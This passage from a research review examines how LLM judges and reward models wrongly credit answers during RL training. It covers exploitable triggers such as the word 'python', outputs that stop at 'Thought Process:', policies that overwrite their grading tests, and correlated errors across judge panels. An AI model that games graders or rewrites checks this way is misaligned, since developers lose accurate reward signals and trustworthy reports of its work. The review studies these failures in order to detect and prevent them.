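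Zhang and colleagues picked the pairs to be hard, so the low scores don't measure how often judges fail on ordinary answers. They also kept some pairs because other judge models had reasoned badly about them, which would lower scores whatever the cause of the errors. Judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%, and rubrics written by people raised accuracy by a further 27 points. Many of the failures therefore came from lacking the right criteria, which leaves a judge with little except surface features to go on.

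A good rubric doesn't remove the problem, because a judge can also take a shortcut on a single criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases from four training runs in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three panel members rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into categories, and a smaller model assigned each case to one. The examples below are hypothetical and use the bicarbonate rubric.

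| Type of wrong credit | Share | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer shows the steps to 780 mEq but never gives the lower dose |
| Implicit content taken as explicit | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq, and the judge supplies the reason for stopping there |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The answer discusses bicarbonate treatment in general, and the judge credits the specific dose |

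The most common fault, at 32.9% of all cases, was marking a criterion as met when the response had only one of two required elements. The grading instructions required every part of a criterion to be met, but they made an exception for lists that begin with "such as" or "including", where one example is enough. A judge could easily apply this exception too widely.

In each of these cases, the judge checks for something that is usually present when a criterion is met, such as the right topic or the first half of the requirement. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly identical for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model.

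Part of the similarity may come from the method. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to mention subject matter, so the categories could not have revealed errors specific to medicine or science. Both judges also graded answers against rubrics from the same collection, and when a collection has many two-part criteria, answers will often meet only half of a criterion, whichever judge grades them. Still, tens of thousands of errors fell into a few recurring types, and a policy could learn to produce answers that trigger them.

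### The pull of a finished answer

A judge can be misled even when it is able to find the correct answer. Zhou (2026) demonstrated this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that answered grade-school maths problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, then identified the trained model's wrong answers using a "hidden anchor", an exact check of the final answer that was withheld from the judge and not used in training.

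He then gave these wrong answers to the original model under different instructions. When told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, the model still accepted 71.9% of them. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. The difference came from whether the judge wrote down its own answer first, not from seeing the candidate answer, which was visible both times.

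Zhou also calculated how often a judge should err if it solves each problem independently of the candidate's solution. It would accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake itself. The model solved about 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The observed rate of 71.9% is about ten times that limit, which suggests that the judge was following the candidate's solution instead of checking it.

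The two figures come from a subset of 128 questions, but the result on the full test of 1,319 is consistent with the lower one. When the model solved each problem before seeing the candidate answer, and accepted only answers that matched its own, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, accepted 3.5% when it answered first. These problems each have a single checkable answer. For a criterion such as "explains why the first correction is partial", a judge has no single answer to work out in advance, so the experiment can't show how much of the leniency in rubric grading has the same cause.

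### What reward models learn from human raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that human raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns their ratings faithfully will learn the errors along with the preferences. More ratings would not help, because they would contain the same errors. Zhou cites direct support from Sharma and colleagues, who found that both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes choose a convincingly written answer over a correct one.

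Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what reward models learn from such data. For each of two collections of human preferences, they trained copies of the same small model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair of answers was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could compare how well the model handled the same pair with and without having trained on it.

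One collection, PRISM, contains answers from 21 different language models. The reward models learned to recognise the style of the models that people generally liked. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when the rater had preferred an answer from a less popular model. In the other collection, the reward models memorised the preferences of people with at most a secondary education. Those people differed from the rest mainly because they had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the subjects they discussed. The reward models also relied too heavily on simple features such as length and on whether an answer complied with the request.

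These results support only part of Yudkowsky's claim. They show that reward models learn patterns in who rated what, but a pattern in ratings is not necessarily a mistake. People may have liked certain models because those models gave better answers. The error occurs when the reward model scores an answer higher because of its writing style, and this could happen even if every rating were right.

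A judge's faults can be hard to trace to its raters, as length bias shows. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

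Answer length affected the choices of all five reward models. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, showed the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. If so, the newer bias comes from the developers' correction rather than the raters' taste. It is just as systematic, but it pushes a policy towards shorter answers.

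All five reward models also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated flatly than to the same answers introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer had that introduction, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also found biases towards the writing styles of particular language models and towards answers in certain positions.

### Judges share their errors

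A panel of judges could outvote each judge's errors if the judges erred in different ways. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer.

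For each pair of judges he calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the size of the panel and φ the average correlation:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

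The correlation between judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, so adding more judges of the same kind could never give the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent judges. A panel of nine was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli's simulation predicts about 94% for a panel whose members err independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

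Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how similar their errors were. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ambiguous items explain some of the overlap in the judges' errors, because judges can share a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent votes rose to 2.67, still far below nine. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes on these tasks. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the labels don't depend on a vote, the nine language models were worth 1.99 independent votes.

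More recent models may be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a newer edition of RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The errors of five small open models, which were right only 66% of the time, had a correlation of 0.20. The strongest models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the small models (0.07).

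Mistakes in the reference labels could produce much of this pattern. Suppose three judges each err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will seem to err on about 8% of pairs. The apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, because all three judges usually disagree with a wrong label at once. Their correlation with a judge that errs a third of the time would be only about 0.1. Both correlations are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. They tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of them, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this result for the open models, whose many genuine errors would hide the effect. Wrong labels are a plausible concern because language models supplied some of the labels in this edition of RewardBench, which led Kohli to avoid it.

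Zhou's experiment avoids this difficulty because grade-school maths problems have unambiguous whole-number answers. It also tests whether judges share errors in the setting that matters for training. Zhou took the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training on its own verdicts, and showed them to judges that were not used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
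|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Acceptance rose for every judge, so the policy had not merely found a quirk of its own judge. Even the strict panel, which rejects an answer if any of its three members objects, accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three training runs, and 55% in the most favourable run.

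The strict panel failed mostly because its members were lenient. If the three judges had made independent errors at the rates in the table, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training, close to the 55% it did accept. Before training, it would have accepted 24% if the errors were independent, but it accepted 44%. The members' errors therefore already overlapped considerably before training, and training then raised the error rates of all three.

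### How selection favours overrated answers

Training rewards the answers that a judge scores highly, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. On the full maths test, Zhou's model went from accepting 72% of its own answers to accepting 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then repeated the training, using an exact check of the final answer instead of the model's verdicts. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge's leniency hardly changed, so the rise in acceptance came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

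After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and no more elaborate than before. They had a clean structure, but their arithmetic was wrong. Zhou concludes that training had made the errors more convincing.

His model was also unusually prone to error. He deliberately kept its accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format that suppressed its reasoning. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is right 80% of the time can have a gap of at most 20 points. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 8.6 points. The outcome also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

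Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write sixteen programs for each of 120 tasks and then judge them itself. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points for a program chosen at random, and by 59 points for the program it rated highest of the sixteen. The top-rated programs passed their tests hardly more often than the random ones (29% against 27%).

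This experiment alone doesn't prove that the errors are systematic. Even a judge with random errors would overrate the answers it selects, because selecting from sixteen answers favours those whose verdicts were too favourable by chance. In training, however, the policy must produce the same kind of answer again to keep earning the reward, and a chance error on one answer doesn't make the same error more likely on the next. The higher acceptance by judges outside the training loop is better evidence, since random errors by Qwen3-4B could not have made Llama or Gemma accept more answers.

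### How much of the error is sampling noise

If most of a judge's errors came from randomness in its word choice, a developer could remove them by averaging several verdicts on each answer.

Chance played only a small part in the judges' errors in Kohli's tests. His nine judges ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, and were still wrong on 28 to 36% of items. Raising the temperature to 0.5 changed the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 71.8% and left the effective number of independent judges at about 2.2. Rewording the prompt and reversing the order of the labels also made almost no difference. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike, with a correlation of 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

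The judges in the temperature test answered with a single word. A grader that writes an explanation for each of twenty rubric criteria samples many more tokens, so its verdicts may depend more on chance. A developer could measure this by grading the same answers repeatedly to separate the noise from the errors that recur every time, which a policy could learn to trigger.

### Patterned errors that earn the policy nothing

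A judge's error can be perfectly predictable and still be useless to the policy. When a judge rejects correct answers to hard problems, the policy loses reward and can recover it only by finding a form of answer that the judge recognises. The policy also gains little from a checker that accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000, because it nearly always has to solve the problem to get that close.

False positives that raise the training reward may not harm the policy's abilities. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, loose programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed scores on tasks outside the training set by only 0.20 points. On closer inspection, only about half of the programs labeled as false positives were actually wrong.

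However, whether an error is harmless can change during training, because the policy's answers keep changing. Nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a language-model judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

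## When a policy learns to exploit a false positive

An exploitable false positive spreads through a feedback loop. If answers with the trigger receive higher rewards than the others in their group, training makes the trigger more common in the next batch, and the false-positive rate rises.

The reward stops rising when every answer in a group contains the trigger. All the rewards in the group are then equal, so the policy learns nothing more from that judge. How well the policy can do the real task at that point depends on what else it learned while learning to produce the trigger.

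### Faults planted in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues studied this process on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one fault at a time in an exact checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers to each. They set the difficulty so that both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a faultless checker.

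The results fall into four categories. Training is ideal when the checker makes almost no errors. It is delayed when true accuracy runs below the ideal curve but ends near the same level. In a plateau, true accuracy rises and then settles clearly below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost zero.

After training, each model answered 500 fresh questions sixteen times. The table gives the share of correct answers.

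| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Credits a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Credits any result within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
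| Credits any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Credits any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when half of its correct answers were rejected, so "delayed" understates the effect. Systematic false positives did far more damage in most cases. The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of that damage, since total collapse could follow even when the initial false-positive rate was very low.

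Performance plateaued under the 10% tolerance because the policy soon learned to give answers close enough to be accepted. By about step 50, the checker credited nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rewards were equal. A tolerance ten times as wide lowered performance by only another 2 to 4 points, probably because the narrower one had already removed most of the reward signal.

Accuracy at a plateau can also overstate how much a model has learned. Untrained Qwen got 20.6% of the sums right at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, where it picks likely tokens more often. Some of the rise to 64.3% under the "Certainly" fault may therefore come from choosing tokens less randomly rather than from better arithmetic.

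### A word and the habit that comes with it

The two word triggers are equally easy to type, and the checker credited both every time. Their effects differed because the policy answered differently with each one. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", training reinforced writing code instead of doing the arithmetic, and because the policy could not run the code, it made up the output. For the sum above, whose correct result is 79.637, one such answer gave −33.054.

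To measure how a trigger relates to correctness, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They score a group of answers with the perfect checker and calculate each answer's true advantage, A*. The conditional advantage of trigger t is the average of A* over Sₜ, the set of answers that contain it:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) · Σ A*(yᵢ) over the answers in Sₜ

Suppose the policy writes ten answers and five are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the true reward are both 0.5, so each correct answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. The trigger appears in four answers, only one of which is correct. The trigger's conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5.

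The faulty checker gives a reward of 1 to all four answers that contain the trigger and to the four correct answers that lack it. The mean reward across the ten answers is now 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each of the eight rewarded answers gets an advantage of +0.5, and the other two get −2. On average, answers with the trigger get +0.5 and those without it get −0.33, so training makes the trigger more common. But only 25% of the answers with the trigger are correct, against 67% of the others. If that 25% held until every answer contained the trigger, accuracy would fall from 50% to 25%, and the checker would no longer reward correct sums over wrong ones.

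Now suppose three of the four answers with the trigger are correct. The conditional advantage is +0.5. As the trigger spread, accuracy would rise to 75% and then plateau when the learning signal disappeared.

### How common the trigger is at the start

The trigger's initial frequency matters too. Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 answers from an untrained model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of them. They then trained a separate copy of OLMo for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that credited any answer containing the phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

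| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt and give no result |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in ordinary working |

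A rare phrase that tends to accompany correct answers can spread, because learning to answer correctly also makes the phrase more common. A rare phrase that accompanies wrong answers tends to fade, and group size probably contributes to this. With four answers per question, a phrase that occurs in 5.9% of answers appears in about a fifth of the groups, if its appearances are independent, compared with about two fifths at 12.8%. In the groups without the phrase, the checker rewards only correct sums, which strengthens habits that compete with it.

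Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Across the four runs, however, the loss doesn't consistently rise or fall with this product. The product is slightly negative for "let me verify", which did no harm, and about twice as negative for "reason step by", which destroyed the policy, while the two phrases with positive products had results between these extremes. Treating the two quantities separately is safer, because frequency affects whether a harmful trigger takes hold, and conditional advantage affects what happens to accuracy if it does.

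The effect also depends on how often the judge makes the mistake. When the checker credited "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This is probably because, if answers with code are nearly always wrong, they earn an average reward of about 0.5 at that rate, so ordinary answers earn more once over half of them are correct.

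### The same fault with a different policy

A trigger's effect depends on the policy as well as the judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word had no effect on it, though it ruined the two base models. But when "Certainly" earned credit, the instruct model settled at a much lower level than the base models. It also collapsed when the judge accepted near misses within tolerances that had only caused plateaus before. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct results, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

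The conditional advantage can even change sign. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the dispute over random rewards, was right more often when it wrote code, so giving it credit for "python" might lead to a plateau instead of a collapse.

Some triggers are hard to produce on purpose. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that marked any answer correct if its length fell within a set range. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the fault only delayed training. The policy exploited the fault more when the range was wide or lay around 300 tokens, close to the length answers reach when training uses a faultless checker.

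The basic pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the evidence comes from one kind of arithmetic problem, with faults far simpler than those of a real judge. When Egashira and colleagues combined two faults, the results became hard to predict. One such checker gave credit for the word "Certainly" but rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English word, and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

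### Why a smaller error can do more harm

A checker that accepts near misses usually accepts them on both sides of the correct result. Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of the accepted range above the correct result, or only the half below it. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers, so its initial error rate was lower, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

If the correct result is 79.637 and the checker allows a 10% error in either direction, it accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6. A policy that makes small errors is most likely to be rewarded if it aims at the middle of this range, which is the correct result. If the checker accepts only the upper half, the middle moves to about 83.6. A policy that aims at the correct result then risks landing just below the range, so it gets more reward by overestimating. Egashira and colleagues also conclude that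 one-sided errors systematically push the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

Real graders could have similar one-sided faults. For example, a grader that accepts doses that are slightly too high, but never ones that are slightly too low, might teach a policy to recommend too much. This could happen even if the grader makes fewer mistakes than one that accepts both kinds of error.

### When the checker rejects nearly every correct answer

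If a checker's only error is rejecting correct answers, training still reinforces only correct answers. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. The policies then learned to produce the few kinds of answer it accepted, so the false-negative rate dropped quickly and accuracy rose after a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

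The arithmetic accuracy figures show only a delay in OLMo's training, but they don't measure how readable its answers are. OLMo's solution cluttered them with repeated words, and a designer who wanted readable answers would count this as reward hacking.

For a checker's errors to delay learning rather than limit it, the policy must also be able to find a form of answer that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every answer to questions in one field, the policy gets no signal from them and can at best plateau in that field. A milder fault can also lower the final score. When the checker rejected correct answers that lacked a certain formula layout, OLMo finished at 84.6%, about 9 points below its clean run.

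In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems using a real rule-based checker and measured its average score on six tests. The score peaked at 55.0 with the checker alone and at 57.3 when a small language model reviewed the answers that the checker had rejected. More training did not close the gap. A policy can learn to avoid one layout that a checker always rejects, but there may be no single format that works when the checker's mistakes vary from question to question.

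### Planted preferences in a rubric judge

Sums have one correct result, while a rubric judge gives partial credit to open-ended text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL for this setting. One language model grades each answer against its rubric. A second copy of the same model looks only for a chosen feature, and the environment adds a bonus when it finds it:

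training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang and colleagues planted four preferences, one per run: particular words or phrases, a warm closing, self-praise, and a rigid layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference twice, once on medical conversations from HealthBench and once on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct.

To find when hacking began, they tracked the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both measures exceeded their thresholds. They repeated the calculation with twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

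They call a preference discoverable if hacking begins early, and they relate this to an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps. For the purpose of this ratio, an answer succeeds if its rubric score is above 0.5. Let p be the share of successful answers that contain the feature and q the share of unsuccessful ones:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature is unrelated to success. If 6% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.57.

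| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrase ("feel free") | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words related to "empower" | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

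The policy never exploited the warm closing on VerInstruct or the rigid layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy discovers a preference sooner when its feature tends to accompany good answers. The two self-praise runs support this, but the other evidence is weak. When they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, the three-part layout had a higher odds ratio than the closing phrase each time (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), but hacking began about 190 steps later with the layout. The tasks also differed, so an odds ratio close to 1 is probably of little use for predicting when hacking begins across datasets.

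Their other measure, exploitability, is how fast the feature spreads once hacking has begun. In most runs its share rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part layout spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A separate test suggests that a larger bonus didn't help because the model was less able to produce the layout. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the required words every time, the warm closing in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%.

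Self-praise was the preference the policy learned most slowly and the one that did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. After training with a planted preference, it scored 36.1 for self-praise, 43.2 for the warm closing and 44.4 for the "feel free" phrase. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where the most harmful triggers tended to accompany wrong answers.

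Hacking can start late, so a short run can miss it. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after 300 steps, they would have concluded that the policy never exploits self-praise. Egashira and colleagues planned 300 steps for their runs with three-word phrases, and some stopped sooner. Steps are not directly comparable between the two set-ups, but some phrases that seemed harmless might have spread with more training. The policy in CHERRL might also have come to exploit the two preferences that it never exploited.

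CHERRL's measure of quality is itself a language model's rubric score. Two of the researchers scored samples from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is close enough to detect a clear divergence, but small changes in quality could go unnoticed. All eight runs also used the same small policy and judge.

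### Collapse with an ordinary grader

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a fault they had not planted, which they found while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 general questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each answer with a reference answer. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its behaviour moved sharply away from the starting model, despite a KL penalty.

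They then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. For 94.26% of them, its entire output was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the other outputs were similar openings with nothing after them. The grader marked about 90% of the outputs as correct. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the policy was doing very well, even though it no longer answered questions.

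Models often begin a solution with such an opening, so the policy didn't have to invent one. It probably stopped writing earlier and earlier until only the opening was left. An answer that ends there is always wrong, so this trigger has a strongly negative conditional advantage, but the grader rewarded it on most questions.

Chance can decide whether a policy learns to exploit a false positive. Zhao and colleagues compare their collapsed run with another that did not collapse. In a study by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten otherwise identical runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which became established within about 170 steps. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

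### A more accurate grader that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a similar failure when they tried to improve their grader. The small language model that reviewed the rule-based checker's rejections had raised the policy's score, so they trained it further on answers labelled correct or incorrect. On a fixed test set, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

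The improved grader did worse than the original as a source of reward. For about 450 training steps, its rewards stayed close to those of GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as a more reliable reference. Then the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, and the policy's test results collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Even its best version before the collapse scored only 55.6, against 57.3 with the original grader. Huang and colleagues saw reward hacking again on a second set of maths problems and on general science questions.

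Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify, a discriminative grader, which gives a verdict directly. The hacked grader was generative and wrote out its reasoning before deciding. With xVerify, the average training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy kept improving. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a misleading answer has fewer ways to influence a grader that writes no reasoning. The other is that training on plain verdicts may teach a grader to ignore irrelevant text. Their comparison can't isolate these effects, because the version of xVerify they used was also twice as large as the hacked grader and was trained on different data.

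When Huang and colleagues gave the original grader meaningless symbols, it also accepted them as correct 23.6% of the time, not far below the 29.5% for the version that the policy later hacked. Yet the policy never exploited the original grader. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to do so, but writing a meaningless symbol such as a brace takes no skill. More likely, the policy rarely wrote such answers, or they earned too little reward to become common.

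Experiments that make a trick more common at the start support this reading. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, models could overwrite the tests that graded their programs. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests, and their true scores stalled. The researchers first trained six models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained the trick. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began using it within 100 steps, and their true scores collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, used it little or not at all.

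Differences between model families are a reason for caution about all of these results. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model, rarely with more than 32 billion parameters. Exploitation starts from what a policy already tends to write, so the triggers and timings reported so far may partly reflect what Qwen models tend to write. Training a larger policy, or one from another family, could lead to exploitation of only some of the same faults, or of different ones.

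## What false positives teach in open-ended tasks

Maths problems have answer keys, so researchers can tell when a policy stops solving the task and starts exploiting its checker. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers usually substitute a stronger judge, which also makes mistakes. Exploitation is also harder to spot because a rubric judge gives partial credit. A policy can gain undeserved credit on some criteria while really improving on others, and its answers can still look sensible.

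### A weak judge against a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with the same settings, twice on their medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge, an open-weight model from OpenAI, makes less than half as many mistakes on these criteria. It also costs much more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common in training.

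Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the panel graded its answers. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close.

To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues defined the exploitation rate. It covers only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the checkpoint before:

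exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. The three panel members all reject four of them, disagree about two and all accept the other four. The exploitation rate is 40%. The two disputed criteria count as deserved, so the rate tends to understate how much of the new credit is undeserved.

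| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 19% and 28% |

By the earlier rough estimate for medicine, about 15% of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, gave the untrained model was undeserved, compared with about 31% for GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge. The credit that the strong judge added during training was therefore nearly as reliable as its credit before training, while the credit that the weak judge added was far less reliable, as one would expect if training favours the answers that judge overrates.

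The policy never sees the rubrics during training, so it has to guess what each one asks for. When Mahmoud and colleagues let the untrained model read the medical rubrics before answering, the panel gave it 0.75 out of 1, far more than training without the rubrics achieved. A policy that is guessing can raise its score by mentioning many likely topics, and a judge that credits near misses probably increases the reward for doing so.

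### How far to trust the exploitation rate

A criterion counts as newly credited even if the judge credited it at an earlier checkpoint and then dropped it. Once a policy stops improving, many of the new credits will come from borderline criteria that flip back and forth, and a panel is likely to reject a good share of those. Part of the rise under the weak judge could therefore occur because the policy has stopped improving. The growing gap between the training reward and the panel's reward is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

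The rates under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are also hard to interpret because the panel's members were hardly better graders than the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the criteria experts passed and those they failed. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. When all three of them reject something that GPT-OSS-120B credits, they are probably right more often than not, but some of the 15 to 28% may be the panel's own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so the contrast between the two judges is more reliable than the exact percentages.

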